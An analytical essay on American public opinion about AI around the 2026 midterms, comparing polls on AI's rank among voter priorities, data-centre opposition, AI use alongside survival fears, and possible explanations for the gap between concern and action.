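Giving respondents a list of issues can raise or lower the share who name a particular one. In a 1987 study by Howard Schuman and Jacqueline Scott, about 2 per cent of people asked to name the country's most important problem mentioned any of four uncommon ones, such as the quality of public schools. When those four were read out as options, 60 per cent chose one of them, although people were free to name something else. After the 2008 election, Pew found that a list can also reduce mentions of the issues it omits. When Pew asked an open question about which issue had mattered most to people's vote, 43 per cent gave an answer that was not among its five standard options. Only 8 per cent did so when the interviewer read out the five. Very few people will therefore name AI if a poll's list omits it, while a list that includes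 it will prompt some people to choose it who would never have brought it up.

### Where AI stood in the midterms

Between 8 and 12 October, AP-NORC asked 1,119 adults which issues were among the most important to their vote in the midterms, and 35 per cent included AI, according to EconoTimes' *Costs and Health Care Lead Voter Concerns Before U.S. Midterms* (2026). The economy got 85 per cent, the cost of living 84, health care 69 and the war with Iran 64. These five figures add up to 337 per cent, so the average person chose more than three of the five, and many of those who chose AI must have chosen several other issues too.

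Few voters named AI when they had to think of an issue for themselves. In July Daniller and colleagues asked 2,779 registered voters which one issue they would most like to hear their local candidates for Congress talk about. Economic matters accounted for 29 per cent of the answers, government ethics and reform for 9 per cent, immigration for 7 per cent and AI for less than 4 per cent. In April, Punchbowl News' *The Canvass Capitol Hill* (2026) asked senior congressional staff to predict voters' three most important issues, and 6 per cent included AI or data centres, against 93 per cent for inflation and the cost of living. The three questions were too different to infer that the September warnings raised AI from 4 or 6 per cent to 35 per cent.

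Gallup asked registered voters about data centres, not AI itself. EconoTimes reports that 30 per cent of those polled between 1 and 19 October called data-centre construction "extremely important" to their vote for Congress, and 47 per cent said the same of the situation in Iran. The data-centre figure is high for what is usually a local planning matter. Iran ranked behind only the economy and health care, according to *The Issues Voters Say Matter Most This Midterm* (Saad, 2026). *Key Issues Shaping American Voters' Choices* (Khatib, 2026) gives 50 per cent for each of those two, apparently from the same survey.

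A single percentage means little because the result depends on what voters are asked, as the figures for the economy show. *Economy Ranks as Top Issue in Midterms for All Voters* (Hartig, 2026) reports that 84 per cent of registered voters in Pew's October survey called the economy "very important", but only 50 per cent called it "extremely important" in the survey Khatib cites. On election day, when voters had to choose one top issue, about 4 in 10 chose the economy and about 3 in 10 the state of democracy, according to PBS News' *AP Voter Poll* (2026). That left about 3 in 10 for health care, Iran, immigration, AI and all other issues. AI's rank among issues is therefore better evidence than its percentage, and it ranked well behind prices, health care and the war.

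A comparison of the polls gives a rough idea of how many people are worried about AI without making it a priority. If 73 per cent are concerned about survival and 35 per cent count AI among their most important issues, then at least

73 − 35 = 38

per cent of adults are concerned but leave AI off their list. That is more than half of all the people who are concerned. The two polls had different samples, each with a margin of error of a few points, so the true figure could be somewhat lower or higher.

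These people may care more about AI than the ranking suggests, because AP-NORC asked what mattered to their vote. In Pew's July survey, half the public agreed with neither party on AI, and the rest split evenly. A voter who considers AI the greatest danger facing the country but sees no difference between the two candidates on it would sensibly choose the one with the better plan for grocery prices.

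### What people did

People's behaviour is stronger evidence of what they believe than their survey answers. If 17 per cent of American adults really think it almost certain that AI could destroy humanity, about 45 million people hold that view. On 5 October, when New York's city council held a hearing on AI safety, the supporters of restrictions outside City Hall were "a small group", according to a photo caption in Ortutay and Sanders's article. One photograph can't show how many people protested elsewhere, and most people never protest about anything. But if 45 million people were that certain, there would probably have been large protests.

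Data centres have provoked much more resistance. Seventy-two per cent of Quinnipiac's respondents opposed building one in their community, and 21 per cent supported it. Local opponents had blocked or delayed dozens of projects by the spring. Tamilla Triantoro of Quinnipiac's business school, quoted in EconoTimes, thinks AI needs public acceptance once it takes up space in a particular town.

Protests against data centres are good evidence that Americans aren't passive about AI, but weaker evidence that they are acting on a fear of it. A neighbour may object to the noise, water use or electricity bill and still be happy with chatbots. Someone who fears extinction gains very little if the data centre is built in the next state instead. The protests do show what people can do when there is a scheduled hearing, an official who can refuse permission and a reasonable chance of winning.

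Many people who say they fear AI also use it. Pew found that the share of American adults who had ever used ChatGPT rose from 18 per cent in 2023 to 34 per cent in early 2025. By July 2025, 60 per cent of adults told AP-NORC that they used AI at least sometimes to look for information, as did 74 per cent of those under 30. If use has not fallen since, that 60 per cent must overlap with the 73 per cent who worry that AI could threaten human survival, so at least 33 per cent of adults both use AI and have that worry. Ortutay and Sanders report that people under 30, who use AI more than adults overall, are also more concerned about it than people over 60.

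One interviewee, a science teacher in Utah called Stephanie Stewart, regularly uses AI to prepare assignments and is deeply worried about what it will do to children. She can consistently use AI carefully and want the government to protect pupils. Giving it up would also achieve very little, since a subscriber paying $20 a month supplies about one part in 190 million of the annualised revenue Anthropic had reached by May. Using AI is therefore little evidence that a person's fear is insincere, just as driving doesn't show that someone disbelieves in climate change.

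### Why worried people put AI low on the list

Trust in others to deal with AI looks weak as a general explanation for why people leave it to them, because there is little sign that worried people have confidence in anyone in charge. Besides the distrust of the companies' leaders, 67 per cent of adults disapproved of Trump's handling of AI, and few registered voters thought either party could solve important problems, according to *Voters favor Democrats on key issues but lack faith in either party* (Beaumont and Sanders, 2026). Some people may be relying on scientists or the courts.

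Psychologists have also suggested that people have a limited capacity for worry, so that concern about one problem reduces concern about others. But people seem able to worry about several things at once. In the autumn of 2026, America was at war and, by Khatib's account, energy prices had risen by 20.4 per cent in a year, yet nearly three-quarters of adults still said they were concerned about AI and human survival. In earlier research, Darrick Evensen and colleagues questioned the same British people before and during the first months of Covid and found that their concern about climate change had not fallen. Hoes and Gilardi's headlines about AI catastrophe didn't reduce concern about present harms either. People still have only one vote and limited free time, so they may not be able to act on every concern.

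A simpler explanation is that people have nearer problems. About 8 in 10 registered voters wanted the next Congress to make lowering the cost of living one of its highest priorities, and about 7 in 10 wanted the same for ending the war (Sanders and Catalini, 2026, *Voters want the next Congress to focus on costs and Iran*). People who can't afford their heating can ask for cheaper heating first without being in denial about AI. If this explanation is right, AI should rise in the rankings once it affects people's bills, jobs or neighbourhoods, and the response to data centres fits this prediction. The explanation accounts less well for concern about the state of democracy, which is about as abstract as AI risk but was still the top issue for about 3 in 10 voters on election day.

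A sense of powerlessness could explain both cases. Voters who fear for democracy can choose between two parties that accuse each other of threatening it, and people who dislike a data centre can go to a planning meeting. Someone who fears superintelligence has neither option. Ron Theusch, a truck driver in Minnesota, told the AP that self-driving trucks might take his job and that people could relate to the killer robots in *Terminator*. He added, "I really don't have anything I can do to control it." But the data don't establish that powerlessness is the main cause, because data centres are nearby as well as possible to stop, and the parties talk about democracy far more than about AI.

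Weakly held opinions about AI could also explain the gap. Such opinions should shift with the wording of the question and have little effect on what people do, and both seem to be true here. Support is much lower for a stop (30 per cent) than for a pause (48 per cent), and few of the 45 million people who are almost certain of the danger have joined protests. But if people were answering more or less at random, the polls would not agree so consistently. Quinnipiac, AP-NORC, CBS and POLITICO all found more support for slowing or pausing AI than for carrying on at the present speed, among Republicans as well as Democrats where the results are broken down by party. Most Americans probably have a settled view about the direction they want, but not about how much they would give up for it. Quinnipiac's question about safety standards mentioned slower development, which is a vaguer sacrifice than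 a higher electricity bill or a smaller pension.

Implicatory denial, in which people accept a danger but don't act on it, describes the gap only if people know of something useful they could do, and it is doubtful that most do. They could write to their representative in Congress, which takes a few minutes and can work if enough people do it, but a poll question about concern doesn't measure how many have. Pollsters would need to ask the same people how worried they are, whether they think a letter would help, and whether they have sent one. The best candidates for denial are people who are very worried and expect a letter to help but have never sent one. Anyone who thinks a letter would be useless may be wrong, but is discouraged rather than in denial.

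A state referendum on independent safety standards would be a stronger test, since people who are worried could act just by voting. If they haven't acted because they feel powerless, the measure should pass by roughly the margin in Quinnipiac's poll. If their opinions are weak, support should drop sharply once AI companies start advertising what the standards would cost.
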